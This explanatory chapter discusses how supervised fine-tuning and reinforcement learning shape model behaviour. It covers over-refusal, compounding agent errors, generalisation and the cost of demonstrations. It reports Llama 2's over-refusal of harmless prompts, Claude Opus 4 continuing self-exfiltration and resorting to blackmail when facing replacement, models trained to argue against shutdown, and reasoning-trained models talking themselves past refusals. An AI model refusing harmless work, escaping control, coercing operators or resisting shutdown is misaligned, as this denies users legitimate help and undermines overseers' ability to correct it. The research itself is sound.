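Examples of refusals can fit more than one rule. If every training prompt that mentions killing, bombs or drugs gets a refusal, a model may learn either to refuse harmful requests or to refuse any request that contains an alarming word. The second rule leads to over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program.

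Meta's Llama 2 chat models seem to have learned something closer to the second rule, since they refused harmless prompts containing alarming words far more often than ordinary prompts. The answers in the training examples also affect which rule a model learns. In 2026, Kim and Kim reduced over-refusal by removing the standard refusals from the answers, without changing the prompts. When the same phrase follows every alarming prompt, a model can easily associate it with the alarming words. Giving a specific reason ties the refusal more closely to the actual harm.

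Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones separates the two rules, and developers need the same contrast in their tests. To test the coding abilities of the Claude 4 models, Anthropic used 150 clearly prohibited requests and two sets of 50 that covered borderline harmful and harmless requests. Without additional safeguards, Claude Opus 4 averaged 88% over the three sets and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 90%. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 85%. But a model that refused too much could receive the same average as one that helped too readily, so separate results for each set would be more informative about over-refusal.

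### Errors that build up over a long task

A poor answer in a chat usually wastes only one reply, but an agent that edits files or searches the web has to continue from whatever its last action produced. If it looks for a bug in the wrong file, it then has to choose its next step in a situation that a skilled programmer's demonstration would probably not contain. Researchers call this a form of covariate shift, meaning that the situations the model encounters in use differ from those in its training data.

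Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010 for behaviour cloning, which means training a learner to copy an expert's action in each situation. SFT on an expert's completed tasks is behaviour cloning applied to a language model. Let $T$ be the number of steps in a task, and let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's chance of making a mistake at each step, as long as it is in situations that the expert would also have reached. In the worst case, a single mistake takes the learner somewhere so unfamiliar that it gets every later step wrong as well. A first mistake at step $t$ then spoils $T-t+1$ steps, which gives an upper limit on the expected number of wrong steps:

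$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\varepsilon T(T+1)}{2} \leq \varepsilon T^2$$

The usual form of the bound is $\varepsilon T^2$, so doubling the length of the task can lead to about four times as many mistakes. If the learner recovered immediately from every mistake, the expected number of mistakes would be only $\varepsilon T$.

The table works this out for a learner with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, or $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

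| Steps in the task | Expected wrong steps with immediate recovery | Expected wrong steps with no recovery | The bound $\varepsilon T^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |

In a task of 100 steps, the learner has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake, since $1 - 0.99^{100} = 0.634$. With immediate recovery, it gets one step wrong on average. With no recovery, it gets about 37 wrong, about 70 times as many as in a 10-step task. The upper bound of 100 wrong steps is uninformative here, because the task has only 100 steps. Real agents usually fall between these extremes. An agent may learn what it did wrong from a program's error message, but misreading the user's request may affect everything it does afterwards.

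Examples of declining to start a harmful action do not necessarily teach a model to stop one already under way. The Claude Opus 4 system card reports that Claude models generally avoided trying to copy themselves out of Anthropic's control, but when Claude Opus 4 received notes suggesting that it had already done so, it generally carried on. Anthropic attributes this to excessive deference to the user, which here was supposedly an earlier instance of the model. Ordinary training had also done little to discourage the behaviour, and Anthropic added specific countermeasures only very late.

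An obvious remedy is to show the learner what to do after its own mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a method of this kind named DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It repeats the following steps:

1. The learner attempts the task, sometimes with the expert choosing some of the actions, and the software records each situation that arises.
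2. The expert states what to do in each of those situations.
3. The developers add these answers to all the earlier examples and train the learner again.

In the driving game Super Tux Kart, for example, the learner might drift towards the edge of the road. An expert driver seldom gets there, so ordinary demonstrations would contain few examples of steering back. With DAgger, the expert supplies that correction. DAgger did better than earlier approaches in tests on this game, with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

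According to *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), the method also makes the worst-case error grow in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. If the constant of proportionality is 1 and the error rate is still 1%, the limit for 100 steps drops from 100 wrong steps to one. This assumes that the expert can get the task back on course, but if the agent has already emailed confidential data to the wrong person, a correction at the next step can't undo that.

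Language-model agents seem to drift as this theory describes. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) compared agents' attempts with expert attempts, using lists of numbers to represent the content of each step. The mismatch grew as a task went on. An agent could drift without making an error, because approaching a problem differently from the expert would also lead it to unfamiliar situations.

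To correct this, the researchers let the model being trained (the student) begin a task, then had a stronger model (the expert) take over and finish it. The examples therefore start from situations the student actually reaches and show how to complete the task from there. This differs slightly from DAgger, in which the expert comments on each situation but the learner may keep control. It is closer to AggreVaTe, a later method in which the expert also takes over partway through an attempt. Either approach needs an expert who can understand half-finished and possibly muddled work, which may be harder than doing the task from the beginning.

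Later theory is less pessimistic about copying an expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses training with the logarithmic loss, which is also the loss that SFT uses. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, it proves that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2(P_{\text{learner}}, P_{\text{expert}}) \leq \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $D_H^2$ measures how much the learner's whole attempts differ from the expert's, $n$ is the number of complete demonstrations, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies (rules for selecting actions) the learner is choosing from. Doubling the number of demonstrations halves the limit. The formula does not include the task's length, so by this measure a longer task need not require more demonstrations.

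This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which takes the error rate at each step as given. The newer bound is based on how much a learner can find out from complete demonstrations. A demonstration with 100 steps contains more information about the expert's policy than one with ten, so the learner's error rate per step can fall as demonstrations get longer. But the newer result depends on conditions that human demonstrations of assistant behaviour rarely satisfy. Two skilled writers will often respond differently to the same request, and so may one writer on different days. The expert's policy must also be among those the learner can represent. If a human expert checks a fact in a reference book, a model without access to the book cannot copy that policy, however many demonstrations it has.

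## What makes demonstrated behaviour carry over to new situations

Some demonstrations affect a model's behaviour far beyond the situations they show, while others have little effect even in very similar situations. One difference is whether a response explains why an action is right or only shows the action. Imitation itself may also limit how far behaviour carries over, and a model might learn more general lessons from reinforcement learning.

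### Showing an action and explaining it

In May 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison. After Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in tests, the researchers first tried training on scenarios much like the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of these scenarios, and another model selected transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these transcripts (30 million tokens). The average rate of misconduct across the three kinds of test fell only from 22% to 15%, even though every transcript showed the assistant turning down an opportunity for misconduct very similar to those in the tests.

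The researchers then changed the responses by having Claude write them with an extra instruction in its system prompt, for example to oppose deception, admit uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They removed this instruction before training, so that the model would learn to respond the same way without it. Training on the best of these datasets reduced misconduct to about 3%. The results were similar when the researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

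Two of the published responses show what the extra instruction changed. The assistant behaves well in both, but the response written with the instruction gives much more attention to why. In the response written without it, an assistant that inspects damaged fishing boats has a chance to sabotage a rival system. It considers its urgent tasks, the rival's safety record and its own goals, then rejects sabotage in a single sentence because it would compromise its integrity. In the response written with the instruction, an assistant could falsify performance data that will be used against it. It considers honesty, the company's rules and the unfairness of the measure, and decides to object through proper channels.

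This comparison was between a little ethical reasoning and a lot, since even the first response gives a reason. The reasons appeared in the visible response because Anthropic had turned off the model's separate thinking step. Misconduct also fell further when the training prompts before the well-behaved responses still included an instruction to "stop at nothing" to achieve the model's goals. This may have taught the model to behave well even when its instructions encourage misconduct.

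### Advice to people facing dilemmas

Training on near copies of a test makes the test less informative. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that closely resembled a blackmail test, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in that test. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. The researchers therefore looked for training examples that were unlike the tests but still improved the results.

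The best dataset tested consists of conversations in which a user asks for advice about a dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant's only role is to help them think it through. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations reduced misconduct to about 1%, while the test-like scenarios took 85 million tokens to reach the same level. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misbehaviour in an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of situations.

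In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid describes attacks that move faster than staff can approve a response. Automatic defences need human approval to affect more than 10% of the network, a limit set after an automatic defence cut off 47,000 customers. The architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to choose a number, because it lacks the necessary knowledge and the decision should involve operations staff, executives and possibly regulators. It suggests allowing immediate automatic action where the effects are small and easy to reverse, and requiring human approval for anything that could cause a serious outage. It also asks whether a faster approval process would solve the problem.

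Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 to produce the advice data in six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Think of scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem and the stakes are moderately high, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Write a first draft of the prompt.
4. Review the prompt and improve it, for instance by removing background that a real user would not bother to give.
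5. Write a response, with a temporary instruction in the system prompt that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
6. Review the whole conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the response to follow it as closely as possible.

The researchers left out individual steps to see which mattered. Without the improvements to the prompts in step 4, misconduct was 2%, which is within the margin of error. Without the final rewrite in step 6, it was 19%, little better than the 22% before this training. So neither asking for advice instead of action nor the temporary instruction was enough by itself. Anthropic believes the rewritten answers work because they teach ethical reasoning. But a rewrite can also improve the advice itself, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

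The advice data are also more closely related to the tests than their format suggests. The researchers began by giving Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asking it for relevant principles from the constitution. The power-grid example is about how much an automated system should do without human approval, which is close to the question an AI agent faces when its operators want to replace it. The result shows that a principle can carry over from advising to acting, but it is weaker evidence that the data would prevent a kind of misconduct nobody had in mind when writing them.

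The trained model's reasoning in the blackmail test resembles the advice. The model listed five options, including blackmail and telling the company's leaders about the affair. It rejected both as misuses of private information, noted that the company had approved its replacement through a legitimate process, and decided to comply.

Models can also learn the reasons for good behaviour from documents about an assistant. Anthropic trained models on many documents discussing Claude's constitution, along with fictional stories that describe a character's thoughts while making a decision. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Models trained on the same documents rewritten as questions and answers remembered the constitution less accurately. Anthropic suspects that models learn facts mostly from documents, and learn from chats how to use those facts. A chat full of unfamiliar claims might even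 teach a model that the assistant makes things up.

### A replication with boxed answers

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied the effect of reasons on a small scale by training a model to put its final answer in a box, whatever the question. This habit is easy to measure, and it stands in for behaviour a developer might always want, such as a customer-service assistant naming the company it works for.

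Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 150 simple mathematics problems. In one of them, Sara buys 3 packs of 8 pencils, and the solution ends with $\boxed{24}$. In a second version of the dataset, they began every solution with a sentence saying that the model always puts its final answer in a box, and changed nothing else. They then gave the fine-tuned models prompts from seven areas outside mathematics, including gift ideas, factual questions and technical help. They also tested versions that began with sentences unrelated to boxes.

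| First sentence of each training solution | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| None added | 10.3% |
| Various neutral sentences | 21.5% to 24.7% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems" | 62.5% |
| The rule about boxes | 94.5% |
| The rule about boxes, with the box itself left out of the loss | 97.4% |

With examples alone, the model used boxes mostly in mathematics, but with the rule added, it used them almost everywhere. This happened even when the researchers left the boxed answer out of the loss, so that no training step directly rewarded producing it. They think the model learns to write the rule, and its answer then follows what it has just written. Giving an untrained model the same opening sentence also makes it more likely to use a box. The rule did not have to come first, since a slightly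 newer model boxed 95.6% of its answers after training on solutions that stated the rule anywhere in the first five sentences.

The neutral sentences are harder to explain. A remark that the question belongs to a larger set doesn't mention boxes, yet it raised the rate from 10.3% to 62.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy have no firm explanation, though they suggest that the sentence may make any prompt look like a problem that needs a formatted answer. Adding text to a demonstration can therefore change how far a habit spreads even if the text gives no reason for the habit, so an experiment that compares long explanations with bare answers may overstate the effect of the explanations. The sentence about boxes is also a rule rather than a reason in the usual sense, because it doesn't explain why a box is useful.

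Their experiment on animal welfare varied the reasons given for the same recommendation. GPT-4.1 answered 500 everyday questions about animals, such as whether there is any good reason to kill a harmless spider instead of moving it outside. One version of the answer recommends moving the spider because it may have experiences that matter morally. A "stripped" version recommends moving it because that avoids mess. The researchers trained separate copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on each version and tested them on 200 new prompts. Models trained on the moral reasons expressed more concern for animals than the model trained on practical ones, but did not bring up animals in coding tasks, where the subject was irrelevant.

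The judge in this experiment scored expressed concern, which only the moral answers demonstrated. A model trained on the stripped answers might still advise people to move the spider. The scores therefore show that the reasons carried over, but are weaker evidence of whether the recommended actions did. A third experiment, which trained models to argue against being shut down, has a similar weakness because even its stripped answers included practical arguments for keeping the system running.

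### The claim that SFT memorises and RL generalises

If explanations only make up for a weakness of imitation, RL might avoid that weakness. Chu, Zhai and colleagues argued in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) that SFT tends to make a model reproduce its training data, while RL teaches it rules that it can apply elsewhere. They began with a round of SFT on an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that can read text and images. They then compared more SFT with RL, in which a program checked each answer and the model could revise it.

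In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included this rule. Suppose the cards are 2, 3, 4 and a king. Under the training rule, 3 × 4 + 10 + 2 makes 24. Under the new rule, the same combination makes 27, and a correct answer is 13 + 3 + 4 × 2. A model that has learned to read the rule, rather than to count every king as 10, can adapt to the change.

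In the other task, the model followed written directions through city streets. It learned to give its moves as compass directions, such as "northeast", and then had to use relative ones, such as "slightly right". The table shows the share of card games solved and the share of correct navigation steps under the changed rules.

| Task | Starting model | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
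| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

RL improved every score and SFT reduced every score, but SFT's losses account for most of the gap. In the text version of navigation, RL gained 11 points and SFT lost almost 80. Chu and colleagues also found that RL needed the initial round of SFT to give the answers a consistent format.

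### Prompts that never change

The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% seems to come more from the model still answering "northeast" when the prompt asks for "slightly right" than from a loss of navigation skill. Lin, Sang and colleagues tested this kind of explanation in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (October 2025), using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In their Sokoban training data, the four moves were always called up, down, left and right, so a model could reduce its loss without reading the part of the prompt that named them.

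After this training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 98% of ordinary puzzles, but none when the prompt renamed the moves as numbers, letters or symbols. When the researchers kept the new names in the prompt but scored the answers by the old ones, it succeeded 93% of the time. It could still solve the puzzles, but it was ignoring the new names.

Replacing the names of the moves with random words in each training example forced the model to read the prompt. This fixed the problem with new names but did not help with harder puzzles, which had a larger grid and two boxes instead of the small grid and one box used in all the training puzzles. For the harder puzzles, Lin and colleagues used demonstrations with written reasoning. The table gives the results for the Qwen model.

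| Training | Ordinary puzzles | Renamed moves | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT, answers only, varied names | 91% | 84% to 92% | 9% |
| SFT, with reasoning | 100% | 22% to 80% | 28% |
| SFT, with reasoning and varied names | 100% | 97% to 100% | 40% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 55% to 76% | 10% |

Varied prompts and reasoning solved different problems, and SFT with both did better than RL on every Sokoban test and in most cases in the card game. One exception was a Llama model that solved 37% of five-card hands after RL and 23% after SFT.

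The comparison favoured SFT. The researchers used the test results to choose when to stop training, reporting the version of each model with the best average across the tests. The RL baseline was also sometimes weak, with the Llama model solving only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles after RL. With only two tasks and two models, the experiment shows that SFT can generalise well under the right conditions, but not that it usually matches RL.

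### Training for long enough, on good solutions

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (April 2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues suggested that some earlier studies had stopped training too soon. They fine-tuned Qwen base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, correct solutions from a stronger model, then tested the models on other subjects. After a single pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter model was much better at mathematics but had improved little in science and coding and had become worse at following instructions. This matched the earlier findings.

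The researchers then continued training to eight passes. Scores on several of the other subjects fell at first, recovered, and ended above those of the base model. Accuracy rose from 44.1% before training to 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 37.5% to 55.1% on a coding test. The model's responses became very long early in training, then shortened as its scores recovered. Ren and colleagues think it first copied the length of the solutions and only later learned to use the reasoning in them.

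When the amount of training was fixed, repeating a smaller set of examples worked better than using more examples once. A model trained for eight passes over about 2,500 problems scored 59.9% on the science questions, while one trained for a single pass over 20,000 problems scored 46.8%. Both used the same number of steps and the same batch size. Much more aggressive training eventually hurt performance, even in mathematics, so more passes do not always help.

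The solutions also made a large difference. When the researchers replaced them with human-written solutions to the same problems, which were often short and sometimes missed steps, the science score fell to 38.4% and the coding score to 20.4%, both below the base model's scores. Short solutions taken from the stronger model's answers raised the two scores to 48.3% and 40.3%. These may have worked better because they were of higher quality, or because the stronger model came from the same Qwen family as the trained model, which may have made its style easier to learn.

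Training on long solutions to a simple number game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, also raised the science score to 53.0%. The game contains no science, so the model had probably picked up general habits such as checking results and going back after mistakes. This worked only for capable models. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or nothing from the main mathematics data, and its answers stayed long. Length is an unreliable sign of quality for stronger models too. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* cites evidence that accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls.

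The researchers also compared SFT with RL on the same problems, with the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, while results for general abilities were mixed. The researchers do not claim that SFT is better overall, because the two methods used different amounts of computing power and RL depends heavily on the choice of reward.

### Several solutions to each problem

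RL also usually has an advantage in data, because the model writes several solutions to each problem, whereas an SFT dataset often contains only one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tried to remove this difference. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve kinds of general reasoning. RL with eight attempts per problem raised the model's average score on those tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem, about 15,000 in total, improved mathematics about as much as RL but did worse on general reasoning.

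They then enlarged the SFT dataset in stages. SFT came close to RL on general reasoning when trained on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as the model had produced during RL. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts closed the gap and brought the total to roughly 138,000, the same number of attempts as in RL. Hou and colleagues suggest that the incorrect attempts helped because many of them still contained correct steps.

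The source of the solutions mattered too. At the larger size, the best dataset took 90% of its solutions from the RL-trained model and 10% from a stronger Qwen model. SFT on this mixture generalised better than RL itself, but it depended on RL for most of its examples. Lin and colleagues had also taken their reasoning demonstrations from a model trained with RL on the same tasks. These experiments show that a model can learn general skills by imitating good enough examples, but not that a developer could get such examples without RL.

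To find out why more solutions helped, the researchers had a model label the methods used in each one. It identified 138 methods, many of them rare, and larger datasets contained more of the rare ones. Models trained on these larger datasets used rare methods more often on new questions and solved more questions with them.

A simple mathematical model gives the same result. Suppose a question can be solved in $K$ ways, one of which is common in the training data, and let $p$ be the share of training answers that use a particular way. On new questions that can only be solved in that way, the accuracy of a model trained with SFT satisfies

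$$1-\text{accuracy} = O(K^{-3}) \ \text{ if } p \geq \frac{1}{\log K}, \qquad \text{accuracy} \leq \frac{1}{2} \ \text{ if } p \leq \frac{1}{K}$$

For 100 ways and natural logarithms, the two thresholds are about 22% and 1%. RL rewards every correct answer equally, so in this setting the network learns all the ways about equally well and succeeds on any of them. The proof covers a network with one attention layer trained for a single step, so it illustrates the explanation but does not show that large models work the same way.

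Similar work has begun on models that process images. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the training examples to bring SFT closer to RL.

### From checkable answers to values

A program can check whether four cards make 24 or whether a box has reached its target, but not whether the assistant gave the power-grid architect good advice. RL works well on puzzles because these checks make the reward reliable, and SFT can catch up because developers can generate thousands of solutions and use the checks to throw out the wrong ones.

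The available scorers may be poor at judging values. When Anthropic used the preference model from its RL training to select its test-like transcripts, the results were even worse than with the simple check that had reduced misconduct to 15%. The researchers think the preference model was a poor guide to how an assistant should behave in such situations. RL with the same scorer would have reinforced its mistakes. Anthropic reports that the same prompts had similar effects in RL when the rewards were suitable, which suggests that the quality of the judgement matters more than the choice between SFT and RL.

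Some lessons from the puzzles may still apply. Varying the names of the moves in Sokoban resembles what Anthropic did when it added new system prompts and unused tools to the harmful requests in its training data. That also led to better behaviour in unfamiliar situations. In both cases, the model had less chance to tie the behaviour to one kind of prompt. The equivalent of eight correct solutions is less clear. Several good answers to the same dilemma might teach a model more than a single answer would, but they might also conflict about what is right.

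The only direct comparison of SFT and RL in a setting that resembles values favours SFT. Baines and colleagues repeated their trading experiment with a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model that had read documents about following the charter, then trained it with either SFT or RL on cases where the charter and profit led to the same choice. After SFT, it followed the charter 34% more than a control model when the two conflicted. After RL without written reasoning, the difference was only 8%, and both models mostly chose profit. After RL with written reasoning, the model often considered the charter's ideas, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still chose the cheaper crew. The trading world is fictional and the researchers tested RL on only one model, but the result shows that RL does not always preserve the intended motive better than SFT.

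Reasoning can also carry over in harmful ways. Ren and colleagues trained models only on mathematics, then tested them on 300 harmful requests. Training on long solutions made the models much more likely to comply, while training on short solutions to the same problems had a much smaller effect. The models' written reasoning often included justifications for helping, such as that the request was for educational purposes. An automatic check found signs of this in 67.3% of responses after training on long solutions, 31.0% after short ones and 6.3% in the base model. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to keep looking for a way past any obstacle, including their own refusals.

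## The limits of human writers in time, cost, knowledge and skill

Many of the demonstrations that carried over best to new situations were written by models. Claude wrote the advice to people facing dilemmas, and a stronger Qwen model wrote the long mathematical solutions. In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI treated human-written answers as the standard for models to imitate. Developers now rely less on such answers, partly because they take a long time to write and vary in quality. Human writers also know facts that the model does not, and on some tasks they are no longer better than the model.

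### What 10,000 answers cost

Suppose a developer wants 10,000 demonstrations of expert work, each demonstration takes three hours to write, and the experts charge \$400 an hour. The writing takes 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work for one person, and costs \$12 million. If a second expert spends an hour reviewing each demonstration, the total cost rises to \$16 million.

Some experts do charge that much. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers \$400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters advertised up to \$400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, \$170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to \$120 for software engineers. InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) reports that a listing from the training-data supplier Mercor offered financial advisers \$90 to \$150. The title of Advisor Perspectives'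 *Some AI Gig Workers Make \$1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) indicates that a few people earn more still. The table applies these rates to the same 30,000 hours, without review.

| Writers | Hourly rate | Cost of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advisers | \$90 to \$150 | \$2.7 million to \$4.5 million |
| Software engineers | \$120 | \$3.6 million |
| Condensed matter physicists | \$170 | \$5.1 million |
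| Civil rights attorneys | \$400 | \$12 million |
| The highest-paid workers | \$1,000 | \$30 million |

Typical earnings are much lower. A New York Times article by Lora Kelley, also published in The Star as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than \$4 million a day. That averages about \$133 each per day, which the attorneys would earn in 20 minutes. Many of the contractors work part-time. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) mentions a hospital paediatrician in San Francisco who does this work ten hours a week.

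The three hours are also an assumption. An InstructGPT contractor could write an answer of 38 tokens, the average for contractors' own prompts, in a few minutes. A demonstration of agentic work takes much longer, and it must get longer as models improve, because a developer gains little from showing a model a task it can already do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models succeed half the time on some tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. At \$120 an hour, one demonstration of a 27-hour task costs \$3,240, and 10,000 cost \$32.4 million.

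The largest developers can afford this. Twelve million dollars is about three days of Mercor's payments to contractors, and a set of 1,000 answers, as large as LIMA's, would cost only \$1.2 million at the same rates. Coverage is the harder problem. The earlier illustration with five kinds of variation, plus the presence or absence of tools, had 24,000 combinations. Writing five answers for each, at three hours per answer, would take 360,000 hours and cost \$144 million at \$400 an hour. The developer would have to pay for many of the answers to be rewritten whenever it changed how it wanted the assistant to behave.

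### The supply of experts

Mercor's revenue roughly indicates how much developers spend. In July 2026, The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reported gross revenue of \$614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind AI products. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Reflection, the developer of Beam.

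Much larger figures in other articles are annualised, meaning that they project recent revenue over a full year. *Mercor raises \$750M at \$20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) cites a post by Mercor's co-founder Brendan Foody that says the company's annualised revenue passed \$2 billion in June. The research firm Sacra estimates \$3 billion for the end of October.

Most of this money goes to the contractors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's report, puts their share at about two-thirds of revenue, which agrees with the 33% gross margin it gives for the second quarter. Two-thirds of revenue for the whole half-year is about \$410 million. The share also roughly matches the \$4 million a day in the New York Times article, since two-thirds of \$2 billion a year is about \$3.7 million a day.

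People with the right skills are not hard to find at present. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) says Mercor's network has more than five million experts, though it pays only 30,000 of them on a given day. A weak job market has helped. For The Verge, Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, including writers and film-makers who had lost work, in some cases to ChatGPT (published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, 科技迷M, 2026).

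However, the way companies organise the work can reduce its quality. Nearly all of the workers Dzieza interviewed at Mercor said that projects became more demanding over time while the pay and the time allowed for each task fell. A retail specialist had to invent requests that a model could not handle. Her time limit fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, and she began asking chatbots to write the requests, although the data companies strictly forbid this. She then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded like AI. A developer that buys such an example may not notice that it is paying an expert's rate for a chatbot's work.

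Projects also end without warning. Longreads (2026) features a screenwriter who lost seven jobs on four platforms between February and April 2026. High turnover makes it harder for writers to learn a developer's standards, which matters because the model is trained on examples from all the writers.

### Learning poor answers along with good ones

SFT makes no distinction between a careful demonstration and a careless one. Suppose that 90% of writers answer a certain kind of medical question by first asking about the user's symptoms, and 10% guess at a diagnosis. If $q$ is the probability that the model asks, its average loss on this choice is

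$$L(q) = -0.9\ln q - 0.1\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.9$, where it is 0.325. A model that asked 99% of the time would be better for users, but its loss would be higher, at 0.470. Training therefore pushes the model to guess as often as the writers do. If each answer involves five separate choices like this one, and writers get each wrong 10% of the time, the model will make at least one poor choice in 41% of its answers.

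Developers can reduce the problem when they run the model. Many use a setting called temperature, which at low values makes the most probable tokens even more probable. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, and the model's answer is a guess about 1% of the time. This works only if most writers chose well. If most of them guessed, a low temperature would make guesses more frequent.

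Meta's work on *Llama 2* in 2023 is the best-known case of a developer moving away from written answers for this reason. Annotators wrote both the prompt and the answer, which in one example was a poem for remembering the first ten chemical elements. The developers stopped collecting these examples at 27,540, having found that tens of thousands were enough for good results. They were surprised that the model's answers could often compete with human ones, which suggested that more writing would add little. But they checked only 180 examples and did not report how many of the model's answers were competitive, so the result supports their decision about where to spend money better than it supports a claim that the model wrote as well as people.

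Many of Meta's developers preferred written answers at the start of the project, because each one gives the model detailed information about what to produce, and RL had a reputation for instability. They changed their minds partly because RL turned out to take less time and money. They also argue that even skilled annotators write very differently from one another, and that a model trained on their answers learns this variation, including the worst examples. People are more consistent when they compare two answers. A reward model trained on their comparisons quickly learns to give poor answers low scores, and RL then makes those answers rarer. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons, more than 50 for every written answer.

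Meta's annotators also compared pairs of answers and recorded how much better their preferred one was. The reward model for safety matched their choices on 94% of test pairs when one answer was significantly better, but on only 55%, which is close to chance, when the difference was negligible. The developers attributed this partly to the annotators' subjectivity. They also had to collect new comparisons every week, because a reward model becomes less accurate when the language model starts producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

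Stricter review can remove poor answers without any RL, and style guides can make the rest more alike. But answers can also be too similar. In mathematics experiments by Hou and colleagues, models generalised better after seeing several ways to solve each problem, so a developer would want to remove bad answers while keeping the differences between good ones. This requires a reviewer, because neither the loss nor a style guide separates useful variation from poor answers.

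### Facts the model does not know

An accurate answer can also be a bad example if the model did not learn the fact in pretraining, as with Beam's question about who invented "Two-Alarm Chili". John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained why in the talk *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Progress and Challenges* (2023). He suggested thinking of a pretrained model as a network of facts, each held with some degree of confidence, and of fine-tuning as training a small program that turns those facts into answers. Training on an answer that depends on a fact outside the network teaches the program to make things up, while training on "I don't know" when the network contains the fact teaches it to withhold what it has. The Decoder, using Schulman's terms, describes such made-up answers as "pattern completion" without any expression of uncertainty.

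Schulman concluded that imitation alone could not solve the problem and that RL could help. In RL, the scorer needs to know the right answer but does not need to know what the model knows, because the model produces the answer itself. The scores only have to make guessing unattractive. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule for tests that shows how this works. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

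$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is above zero only if $p > t$. With $t = 0.8$, a wrong answer loses 4 points. A model with a 90% chance of being right gains 0.5 points on average by answering, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.5 on average and should say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance, which rewards guessing.

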